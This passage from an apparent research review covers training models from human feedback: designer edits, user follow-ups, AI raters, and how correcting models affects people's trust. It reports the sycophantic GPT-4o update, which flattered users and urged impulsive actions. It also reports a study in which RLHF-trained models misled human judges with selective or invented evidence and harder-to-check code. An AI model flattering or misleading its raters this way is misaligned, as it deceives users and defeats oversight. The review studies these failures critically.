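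An edit takes longer than a rating, so a person can give fewer of them, and the extra detail in each has to make up for that. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 professional designers, who gave feedback on web pages written by a language model. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, drawing boxes on a page with a comment attached to each, and revising a page in design software. A language model then used the comments and drawings to rewrite the pages, and each new version counted as preferred over the original.

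Six members of the research team later looked at pairs from each task without knowing which page the designer's feedback favoured. The table shows how often they agreed with the feedback. The times are averages over the whole session.

| Task | Pieces of feedback | Seconds each | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1,063 | 12 | 49.2% |
| Commenting | 152 | 87 | 57.3% |
| Drawing and commenting | 181 | 73 | 63.6% |
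| Revising | 64 | 207 | 76.1% |

Agreement on the choices was no better than chance. If we treat the rate of disagreement as an error rate, the formula for noisy answers in the section on active learning gives about 13 bits of information for the 64 revisions, 10 for the drawings, 2 for the comments and less than 1 for all 1,063 choices together. These figures are rough, since the researchers could be wrong too. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A program had already removed the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two similar ones, while each revision came with an original that a professional had just spent over three minutes improving.

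Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, supplemented with pairs that an existing model had labelled. They used each reward model to score about 400,000 generated pages and trained the page-writing model on the results. Six members of the team again judged the models, in 405 blind comparisons. The model trained on drawings did best, and the one trained on revisions also beat the original. Training on comments or choices made no difference or made the model slightly worse. The reward model based on 181 drawings also improved two other page-writing models, and judges preferred one of these to GPT-5. The comments may have failed because the language model couldn't turn a remark such as "improve the information hierarchy" into a good revision, whereas a box drawn on the page at least shows where to start.

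### Learning from people using a website

A screenshot doesn't show whether a website's search box works. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, asked 24 people to use websites that two models, Inkling-Small and Qwen3.8-27B, had generated. The study covered 200 sites and produced 355 usable screen recordings, totaling about seven and a half hours. The participants then watched their recordings and wrote comments. Another model, Gemini 3.8, also watched the recordings and listed the problems it found. For comparison, one AI agent tried to use the sites, and another read their code without running them.

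A coding agent then repaired each site according to one set of criticisms. The original model had to learn to write a good site from the prompt, but the agent's work showed how to fix a finished one, so the researchers could not use the repaired site directly as a training example. Instead, they replayed the original model's work, found the step that last wrote each faulty line, and changed it to write the corrected line. They then trained the models on these rewritten records. This method, called RELIEF, keeps the model's original reasoning, which may no longer match the corrected code.

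The table shows the percentage of tasks that a separate AI agent could complete, first on repaired sites and then on new sites made by the retrained models.

| Source of criticism | Number of criticisms | Repaired sites: Inkling | Repaired sites: Qwen | New sites: Inkling | New sites: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81% | 94% | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| AI reading the code | 2,979 | 86% | 97% | 71.7% | 83.2% |
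| AI using the site | 544 | 86% | 95% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| People's recordings | 585 | 85% | 94% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| People's comments | 341 | 83% | 93% | 75.5% | 86.4% |

Criticism from reading the code was the best or tied for best for repairing existing sites but the worst for training. It led to the largest revisions, many of which may have been irrelevant to using the site. That could explain the poor training results, but the study didn't test this. Training on criticism from the recordings gave the best results, and nobody had to put a problem into words. But the recordings also produced more criticisms than people's own comments did, so the comparison partly reflects quantity.

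The differences are also less certain than they look, because each model generated only 14 new sites, with about 13 tasks per site. Training on the recordings increased the number of successful tasks by 11 for Inkling and 13 for Qwen, so one site working or failing could account for either gain. Six people who compared sites in pairs rated the models trained on recordings highest, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

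### Follow-up messages as training data

Most people who are unhappy with an answer reply to it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of those in later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare, and some users praised a model for helping with requests it should have refused.

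The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the new versions. To find out whether the complaints helped, they also had GPT-4o-mini answer the same prompts without seeing them, and answer randomly chosen prompts. These are the scores of one of the smaller models, Mistral-7B, after training on conversations from a public collection called WildChat:

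| Training answers | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, detailed requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, answered afresh | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, using the complaints | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but made its answers to detailed requests much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the instructions. For example, someone may ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the original request with a vegan recipe will be wrong for most people.

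That example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such feedback is more useful than it seems. They first removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, which left about 48%. They also planted errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account, not just the inactive ones. The table shows how often two models fixed the faulty answers with and without feedback.

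| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked another model which version was better without showing it the feedback. For planted errors, it preferred the larger model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%, but that figure is less reliable because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators. Liu and colleagues also used a model to score their results, and that model may have undervalued some improvements. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised answers without training models on them,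 so they haven't shown that the drop on WildBench was a scoring error.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on follow-up messages and got better results. Their method runs the model again on the original prompt, this time with the user's follow-up included, and compares the probability of each word of the original answer. The signal for word i is

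log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for "YES or NO only", the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 60% to 6% once the model has read the complaint, the comma's training signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely. "YES" keeps about the same probability, so training leaves it alone, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

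After training on 14,000 real conversations, the model Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score on one, an instruction-following test, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Three other models mostly improved too, though Qwen3-4B got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The method needs no separate reward model, but it can teach only what the model can already work out from the user's message.

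Li, Pan and colleagues apply the same method more selectively in a system called SLIFT. It splits a message into parts and sorts them by whether every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy them. A factual correction meets this condition, so it changes the model's default behaviour. For optional requests, such as one for a kitchen analogy, a second component learns when the addition would suit the task. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request for a poem. SLIFT did well on two benchmarks of learning from feedback.

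Sorting messages doesn't help if the user is mistaken about the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used simulated users and retrained small models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. On a shopping task, one judge that classified users' reactions mistook polite thanks for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs had results close to those from training on the true outcome, then slowly declined. In a customer-service task, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

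### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used people's approval as a training signal for an update to GPT-4o, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The resulting model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and tried to please them at the expense of honesty or good advice. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With the same scores but ratings at 50%, the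 flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

Before the release, the new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company went by the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was very unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

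By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and hold back a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

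OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It has not published a test of the update without them, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Users can like an answer they know is flattering, but a harder problem arises when they want the correct answer and can't tell which one it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what preference training does in that situation. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge a program. The judges saw answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

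Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
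|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Each reading question had two possible answers, and with the first reward model people did worse than guessing. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

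The programming result follows partly from the design. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because they had found that people usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The models were also small, and the study didn't test whether more time would have kept the judges from being misled. The reading experiments are stronger evidence, because their rewards came from human judgements and nobody had designed those rewards to be misleading.

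AI assistance can help raters, depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. The researchers measured the AI rater's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating how often it reached the same verdict.

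On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much, including when it was wrong.

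As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive forms of assistance made them less accurate. A display that suits beginners may therefore need to change after a few sessions.

### When another model gives the feedback

If an AI rater is more accurate than most people, a developer may let it do most of the rating. People then have to decide what counts as a good answer. GitHub, for example, uses an automatic grader to train its model for suggesting code edits, and its developers write the criteria for a bad suggestion. People also supply the trusted labels used to check an AI rater's accuracy. Jain and colleagues could measure their AI rater's accuracy only because careful human raters had already labelled every sentence.

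Passing the uncertain cases to people works only if the AI rater tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the larger of their two models as a judge. This judge recognised the smaller model's corrected answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without feedback, but 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback. A model may therefore be a worse judge in the cases where a person's comment would help most.

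Self-judgment also failed in the long run for Kongsilp's small models, which improved at first and then got worse, in runs of two weeks and of a year. Showing a model the user's reaction as well can correct some of its mistakes if the user knows the outcome. For example, a customer can say whether an agent ordered the right thing after opening the parcel, but a customer who has only read "your order is complete" has no more information than the model.

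## How giving feedback changes the teacher

People who train a model through feedback learn to give it clearer examples, and they sometimes change what they are asking for. They may also lose confidence in a model that is no worse than before.

### Learning to give clearer examples

Wekinator is a program for building musical instruments that respond to gestures. The performer makes a gesture with a webcam, motion sensor or game controller and tells the program which sound should go with it. Wekinator trains a model on a few such pairs, usually within seconds, and the performer tests the model by moving and listening. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports on seven composers who used Wekinator over ten weeks, 21 students who used it for a course assignment, and a professional cellist who used it with sensors in her bow.

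The program gave no advice about machine learning, so people had to learn from the results. Ten of the students wrote that they had learned to give examples that expressed their intentions more clearly. One advised tilting the motion sensor "all the way, as opposed to only halfway". Some worked out that each class needs about the same number of examples, which the course had not covered.

The students didn't need the model to find an exact boundary, because they would be playing the instrument themselves. To teach an exact boundary, an ideal teacher would choose a pair of examples just either side of it instead of exaggerated ones. Suppose a student records "flat" at 0° and "tilted" at 80°, and the model puts the boundary halfway, at 40°. The student can tilt the instrument anywhere between 60° and 90° in a performance without coming near the boundary. If the student had recorded "tilted"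 at 30°, the boundary would be at 15°, and an unsteady hand might cross it by accident. The disadvantage of the exaggerated examples is that if someone else tilts the instrument to 35°, the model will classify it as flat.

The cellist trained eight classifiers for aspects of her bowing, such as speed and position. One of them kept confusing spiccato with ricochet, two strokes in which the bow bounces on the string. When she looked at her technique, she found that her spiccato was too much like ricochet. Correcting it improved both the classifier and the sound of the cello.

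She found problems like this by playing, and they often would not have shown up in an accuracy score. Fiebrink and colleagues compared her ratings of successive models with their cross-validation accuracy on six of the tasks. In four of the six, models with higher accuracy tended to get lower ratings. An early training set for bow position had the wrong label on every example of one class. The examples were easy to learn, so the model scored well, but it was useless. An interface meant to make people better teachers therefore needs to let them quickly try the model on new input.

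### Changing the goal

Twelve of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use. Some did so because the model failed to learn the gesture they wanted, and others because it did something useful with a different one. Most of the composers had no fixed gestures in mind and chose them by exploring what the model did. The cellist became more ambitious and tried five bowing speeds after a classifier learned to distinguish three.

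Fiebrink and colleagues see this flexibility as a benefit of interactive machine learning when people are free to change what the model should learn or how they use it. A composer who finds a better sound by accident benefits, but a student who abandons a gesture because the model can't learn it has settled for less. That may not matter much if another gesture works just as well on stage. The count of twelve students doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

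Settling is a more serious problem when the teacher isn't free to change the goal. Suppose a classifier finds 95 of 100 heavily spotted leaves but only 40 of 100 faintly spotted ones, so it finds 67.5% of diseased leaves overall. If the teacher decides that faint spots no longer count as disease, the figure rises to 95%, but the classifier hasn't changed and is no more useful to a farmer who needs to catch the disease early.

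An interface could help the teacher notice a changing goal by asking them to save some target examples at the start and testing every later model on them. The teacher could still change the goal, but would see where later models do worse on the original examples. Finding out why the model is failing before giving up on a goal would also help, since a new feature may solve a problem that more examples can't.

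### Correcting boxes and trusting the model less

Teachers also form an opinion of the model as they correct it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested how correcting affects that opinion. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around what a program had supposedly identified as human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves to control the errors. Everyone saw 18 photographs with mistakes, but accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

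About half the participants only said whether each result was correct. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. After each round, everyone estimated the system's accuracy. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably".

People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of accuracy and lower trust ratings whether the system improved or not (p < 0.01 for both). The researchers had expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections and less if it didn't. People did notice the changes in accuracy, since those who saw an improvement were more likely to report one. The effects were modest. Correcting boxes accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in how far estimates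 were from the true accuracy.

The people who corrected boxes also believed the system was learning from them, so the two groups differed in two ways. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these two factors in the first of three new experiments. Some people corrected boxes and others only judged them. The researchers told half of each group that the system would update. Accuracy was always 80%.

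The second and third experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A naive Bayes classifier predicted the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that had contributed most. The researchers had reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so the classifier treated them as signs of history. One group gave the system no feedback, a second corrected the predicted subject, and a third also changed and reordered the five words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system would learn from their feedback, but again it never changed. All three groups also rated how relevant the words were.

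| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Faces in photographs | Subjects of passages | Subjects of passages, in varied order |
| People analysed | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| Most detailed feedback | Redrawing boxes | Changing the five words | Changing the five words |
| Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Borderline (p = 0.050) | None found (p = 0.389) | None found (p = 0.422) |
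| Effect of feedback on trust | None found | None found (p = 0.431) | None found (p = 0.226) |
| Estimated accuracy from first round to last | Fell | Rose | Rose |

The first experiment only weakly supports the claim in Honeycutt and colleagues' abstract that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Trust did not differ significantly, and the result for estimated accuracy just missed significance. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, and that result was also close to the threshold. Two of the experiment's four groups came from the 2020 study, so it isn't an independent replication, and the evidence that correcting boxes lowers trust comes mainly from that earlier study.

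Telling people that the system was updating made no significant difference to any measure. But the people who were told this agreed only mildly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7 on average), so the experiment was not a strong test of whether believing the system is updating has an effect.

### Why corrections might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference between the tasks is whether the feedback has a right answer. Part of a photograph either contains a face or doesn't, so redrawing a box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. Which five words best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the machine to think the way you do.

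This explanation doesn't easily account for the second group in the textbook experiments. The subject of a passage also has a right answer, yet people who corrected it trusted the system about as much as people who gave no feedback. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite effect. In that study, 180 people reviewed a classifier that was about 76% accurate at distinguishing hockey emails from baseball emails. People who could correct its labels or suggest words were less frustrated and trusted it more than people who could do neither.

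Effort alone doesn't explain the results. Changing and reordering words takes work, and the textbook experiments lasted 19 and 24 minutes on average, compared with 11 for the photographs. Yet the people who changed the words didn't trust the system less.

Where people spend their effort may matter. Suppose someone takes 3 seconds to confirm a correct photograph and 10 seconds to fix a wrong one. At 80% accuracy, errors make up 20% of the photographs but take 45% of the time. Someone who only judges each result spends about 3 seconds on every photograph, so errors take 20% of the time. In the textbook task, people had to read every passage and rate its words, which spread their effort more evenly. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest in the 2020 paper that correcting errors makes them more memorable.

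This would also explain Smith-Renner's result. Everyone in that study, including the people who couldn't give feedback, told the researchers the correct label of each email, so all the groups had to pay attention to the errors. The researchers also asked whether people would trust the model in future, after promising those who gave feedback that it would learn from them. The people who gave feedback may have been rating the improved model they expected to get. The robot Simon's teachers fit the pattern too, since they underestimated what it had learned when its questions kept drawing their attention to what it didn't know.

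The tasks also differ because the highlighted words show reasons for a prediction, which a box around a face doesn't do. Seeing those reasons may have led people to think the textbook system was improving. But all three groups saw the highlighted words, so the words can't explain why more feedback made no difference to trust.

The textbook experiments may also have missed a real effect. If changing words had lowered trust as much as correcting boxes did in 2020, the second experiment would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting it and the third about a one-in-two chance. The chance of both missing it is about one in six. To test directly whether attention to errors lowers trust, an experiment could keep the task the same and have some people redraw correct boxes as well as wrong ones. If attention to errors is the cause, their trust should fall less than that of people who redraw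 only wrong boxes.

Until someone runs that test, a designer can reduce the risk with little effort. The interface could show a running count of correct and incorrect results from a random sample, so that the teacher doesn't have to judge accuracy from memory. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest warning people who have spent a disproportionate amount of time on a system's weaknesses. Unjustified distrust can be dangerous after training. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators who distrusted automatic alarms disabled them, and accidents increased.

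### Whether early mistakes bias later feedback

If errors are memorable, it may also matter when people see them. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave 110 students a tool for searching 30 cooking videos. The students judged whether the kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others poorly, such as pineapples. Some students began with the rules it handled well and others with the rules it handled badly.

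Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules (p < 0.05), apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in each case. Explanations did not remove the effect. They made people more confident when predicting what the tool would do, but people were right about 60% of the time with or without them, compared with 50% for guessing.

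This could be a problem for explanatory interactive learning, where the program determines which explanations the teacher sees first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces with a box that supposedly showed what the model, again fictitious, had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

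In the first experiment, 359 people corrected a model on 40 photographs in one session. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 photographs each. The model's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%. The researchers then announced an update, and everyone had the same second session, with accuracy at 60%.

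The table shows how much people's final boxes overlapped with the true position of the face and with the model's box, where 1 is complete overlap.

| | Accuracy rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session: overlap with the true position | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| One session: overlap with the model's wrong boxes, difficult photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Second session: overlap with the true position | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
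| Second session: overlap with the model's boxes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The clearest effect, in the second row, is that people who had seen many early mistakes followed the model less when a photograph was difficult and the model's box was wrong. Someone who placed every box perfectly would still score about 0.13 on this measure, because half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by 25%. Above that baseline, early mistakes roughly halved people's tendency to follow a wrong box, from 0.11 to 0.06. This reduction made little difference to the overall quality of their feedback.

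Between sessions, the order had no significant effect on agreement with the model, and the small effects on accuracy were inconsistent. The order did not affect ratings of trust and accuracy in either experiment. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because every group heard the announcement.

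The difficulty of the photographs mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, the overlap with the true position was 0.88 for easy photographs and 0.62 for difficult ones. A designer who wants better corrections would probably gain more by showing people clearer images or giving them more than six seconds than by reordering the examples.

Several differences in design could explain why Nourani and colleagues found larger effects. Their participants chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool. Trusting it also saved them a lot of work, because otherwise they had to watch the videos themselves. Pesenti's participants had to look at every photograph anyway and could usually see where the face was. The cooking tool's errors were also concentrated on particular ingredients and actions, so students who started with different rules learned different things about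 it. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

Order therefore seems to matter little when people correct one answer at a time and can check it for themselves. It deserves more attention in a tool that people explore freely, where Nourani and colleagues recommend a guided introduction, which could show both strengths and weaknesses.

Active learning doesn't give the teacher a representative view of the learner. A learner that selects the examples it is least certain about may seem worse than it is. The teacher may also miss its worst mistakes, because the learner rarely selects examples it gets wrong with high confidence. Adding some randomly chosen examples, and marking them as random, would help the teacher judge the learner more fairly.

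### Workload and fatigue

Telling teachers what to look for can make their work easier. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by choosing the better of two movements. The arm had to keep the mug upright and close to the table while avoiding a laptop and a person. In some conditions, the program prompted people to concentrate on the requirement it had the least information about.

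With this guidance, people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire (p = 0.002 for both). The robot also learned a better reward. But people did not clearly prefer the guided version, and some disliked focusing on one requirement. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" it over the others.

That participant had noticed a real weakness. If people judge only the distance from the person, their answers don't show how to balance that distance against the distance from the laptop. In simulations where earlier teaching had neglected just one requirement, guided answers helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the guidance as the robot learns, but haven't tested when to do this. In the study with people, the program was also given the exact requirement that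 earlier teaching had neglected, whereas a real robot would have to estimate it.

The researchers also compared these workload scores with those of 12 other people from an earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Choosing between movements was much less physically demanding, at 3.8 points compared with 31.7. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.205), and it shrank to 20.1 compared with 22.7 when physical demand was excluded. Choosing between movements may therefore reduce physical effort without reducing mental effort much, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

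More detailed controls can also add to the teacher's workload. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more control over a system had to think harder and used the controls less. An interface could start with simple corrections and offer more detailed controls when a simple correction fails.

These experiments provide little evidence about fatigue. In Pesenti's single session, people who saw most of the wrong boxes in the second half corrected them slightly better (0.70) than the group whose model stayed at 60% (0.67). If the difference is real, practice may have outweighed tiredness over 40 photographs. In Honeycutt's first experiment, everyone's opinion of the system fell over about 11 minutes, which could reflect boredom. But opinions rose during the longer textbook experiments, so time alone doesn't explain the drop. A person who labels data all day may behave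 quite differently from someone who does it for 20 minutes.

### Feedback that seems to have no effect

In psychological studies from the 1990s, people trusted a decision more when the group or its leader considered their views, and less when they gave their views and were ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues, who describe these studies, expected people to respond to software in the same way.

Their own results only partly support this. The system in the 2020 study ignored all corrections. People who happened to see accuracy rise were more likely to believe the system had used their corrections properly than those who saw it stay the same (p < 0.05), but they did not trust it significantly more. In the textbook experiments, people thought the system was improving when it wasn't, including those who had given no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that people generally expected a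 model to improve even if they had given no feedback. A teacher's sense of progress is therefore poor evidence that the feedback is working.

Teachers can also wrongly conclude that their feedback had no effect, because a real update may change nothing they can see. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Stumpf and others in which people who saw no meaningful result from their feedback became more frustrated than if they had not been able to give any. To make changes visible, EluciDebug marked every prediction that the last action had changed. If nothing has changed, the interface can show that and suggest a different kind of correction. If the model won't update until next week, the interface can show that when the person gives the feedback.

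Seeing a model's reasons without being able to respond to them can also be frustrating. In Smith-Renner's study of the weaker email classifier, people had an especially bad experience when they saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. People were less frustrated overall with a second classifier, which was about 95% accurate, but they trusted it less when they were asked to suggest words without seeing which ones it already used. Someone who can't see that the model already relies on "goalie" may waste a correction by suggesting it.

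## Measuring whether the loop works

An accuracy score at the end of a session measures one person's work with a tool, so it can't show how well the tool would work for someone else. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* describes a 2025 test in which five people used two programs, CellPose and µSAM, to outline organoids (small clumps of laboratory-grown tissue) in microscope images. The average score on test images was 0.42 with CellPose and 0.51 with µSAM, and the standard deviations between people were 0.05 and 0.02. The typical difference between two CellPose users was therefore more than half the difference between the programs, so a study with one user per program could have badly misjudged how the programs compare.

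Results also depend on how researchers score the models. EluciDebug's advantage, for example, reversed under a different set of features. A fuller evaluation needs at least four measurements, each with its own baseline.

| What to measure | How | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Accuracy on new examples that the teacher has not seen or corrected | A model made another way in the same amount of human time |
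| Human time | The whole session, including looking, waiting and setting up | The fastest existing way to do the job equally well |
| The teacher's understanding | The teacher's estimate of accuracy, or predictions of what the model will do | The model's true behaviour, and the answers of people who gave no feedback |
| Repeatability | The spread of results between teachers | The spread when one teacher does the same job twice |

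The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In a 2026 study of surgical videos described in the same review, two trained people took 6.34 minutes per video by hand and 3.56 minutes, or 44% less, when correcting a model that they retrained as they went. But with SAM2, a ready-made model that outlines objects in video, they took 1.60 minutes.

### One outline or many

Medical image segmentation is a good test case because the work is slow and needs experts. Segmenting a scan means marking which pixels belong to an organ or a tumour, and the marked pixels are called a mask. A correction, like a brushstroke in Crayons, can be meant to improve both the current mask and the model that will segment the next patient's scan, but improving one doesn't show that the other has improved.

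Whether a system's weights change doesn't always show which goal it serves. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* gives examples of systems that update their weights without learning for later images, and of systems that learn for later images without updating their weights.

| System | What a correction changes | Intended to help with later images? |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | The input for the current image | No |
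| BIFSeg | The model's weights, fitted to the current image | No |
| RootPainter | The model's weights, trained across many images | Yes |
| MultiverSeg | A store of finished images that the model consults | Yes |

The organoid study measured both outcomes, and a different program did better on each. CellPose gave slightly better masks than µSAM during annotation (0.76 compared with 0.72) but did worse on the test images. People worked equally fast with both, at 0.7 seconds per object. µSAM was therefore the better choice for someone who needed a model for later images, though CellPose might have suited someone who needed only the finished masks. Only five people took part, so neither ranking is certain.

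RootPainter's developers compared correcting a model's mistakes with ordinary annotation for the same length of time, the right baseline for a reusable model. They then checked how well each model's measurements matched the true ones on new images. Measurements from the models trained by correction explained 80% of the variation in the true measurements, compared with 75% for ordinary annotation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two of the developers did all the annotating and always did the corrections first, so practice may have improved the results for ordinary annotation.

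One physician outlined 933 hearts with a later version of the program. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand. But the early hearts took longer than they would have by hand, which the figure for the last ten doesn't reflect. If the slow start had added ten hours, for example, the physician would have had to outline about 120 hearts at the later speed to make up for it. The study also had only one teacher, and adding more hearts wouldn't help us predict how another physician would do.

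### What a log of corrections leaves out

It is tempting to measure a model's quality from the session itself, by counting how much the teacher corrects. But a teacher may leave an area unmarked because it is right, because they missed the mistake, or because they meant to come back to it. If teachers mark only real errors, then

share of areas marked = share that are wrong × share of wrong areas that the teacher marks

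Suppose the teacher marks 10% of the areas on display as wrong. The model may have been wrong in 10% of them and the teacher caught every error, or it may have been wrong in 20% and the teacher caught half. The log would be the same in both cases. So a falling number of corrections might mean that the model is improving or that the teacher is getting tired.

A second expert could estimate how many errors the teacher missed by checking a random sample of the unmarked areas. If 10% of the sample had errors, the model would be wrong in about 19% of all areas (the 10% that the teacher marked, plus a tenth of the other 90%), and the teacher would have caught just over half of the errors.

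### Fewer clicks, the same work

Many papers measure human effort in clicks, which can be counted without timing anyone and can even be simulated. But suppose an old tool needs ten clicks per image at 3 seconds each, and a new one needs five clicks at 6 seconds each because its remaining errors are harder to find. A paper that counted clicks would report a 50% reduction in effort, even though both tools take 30 seconds per image.

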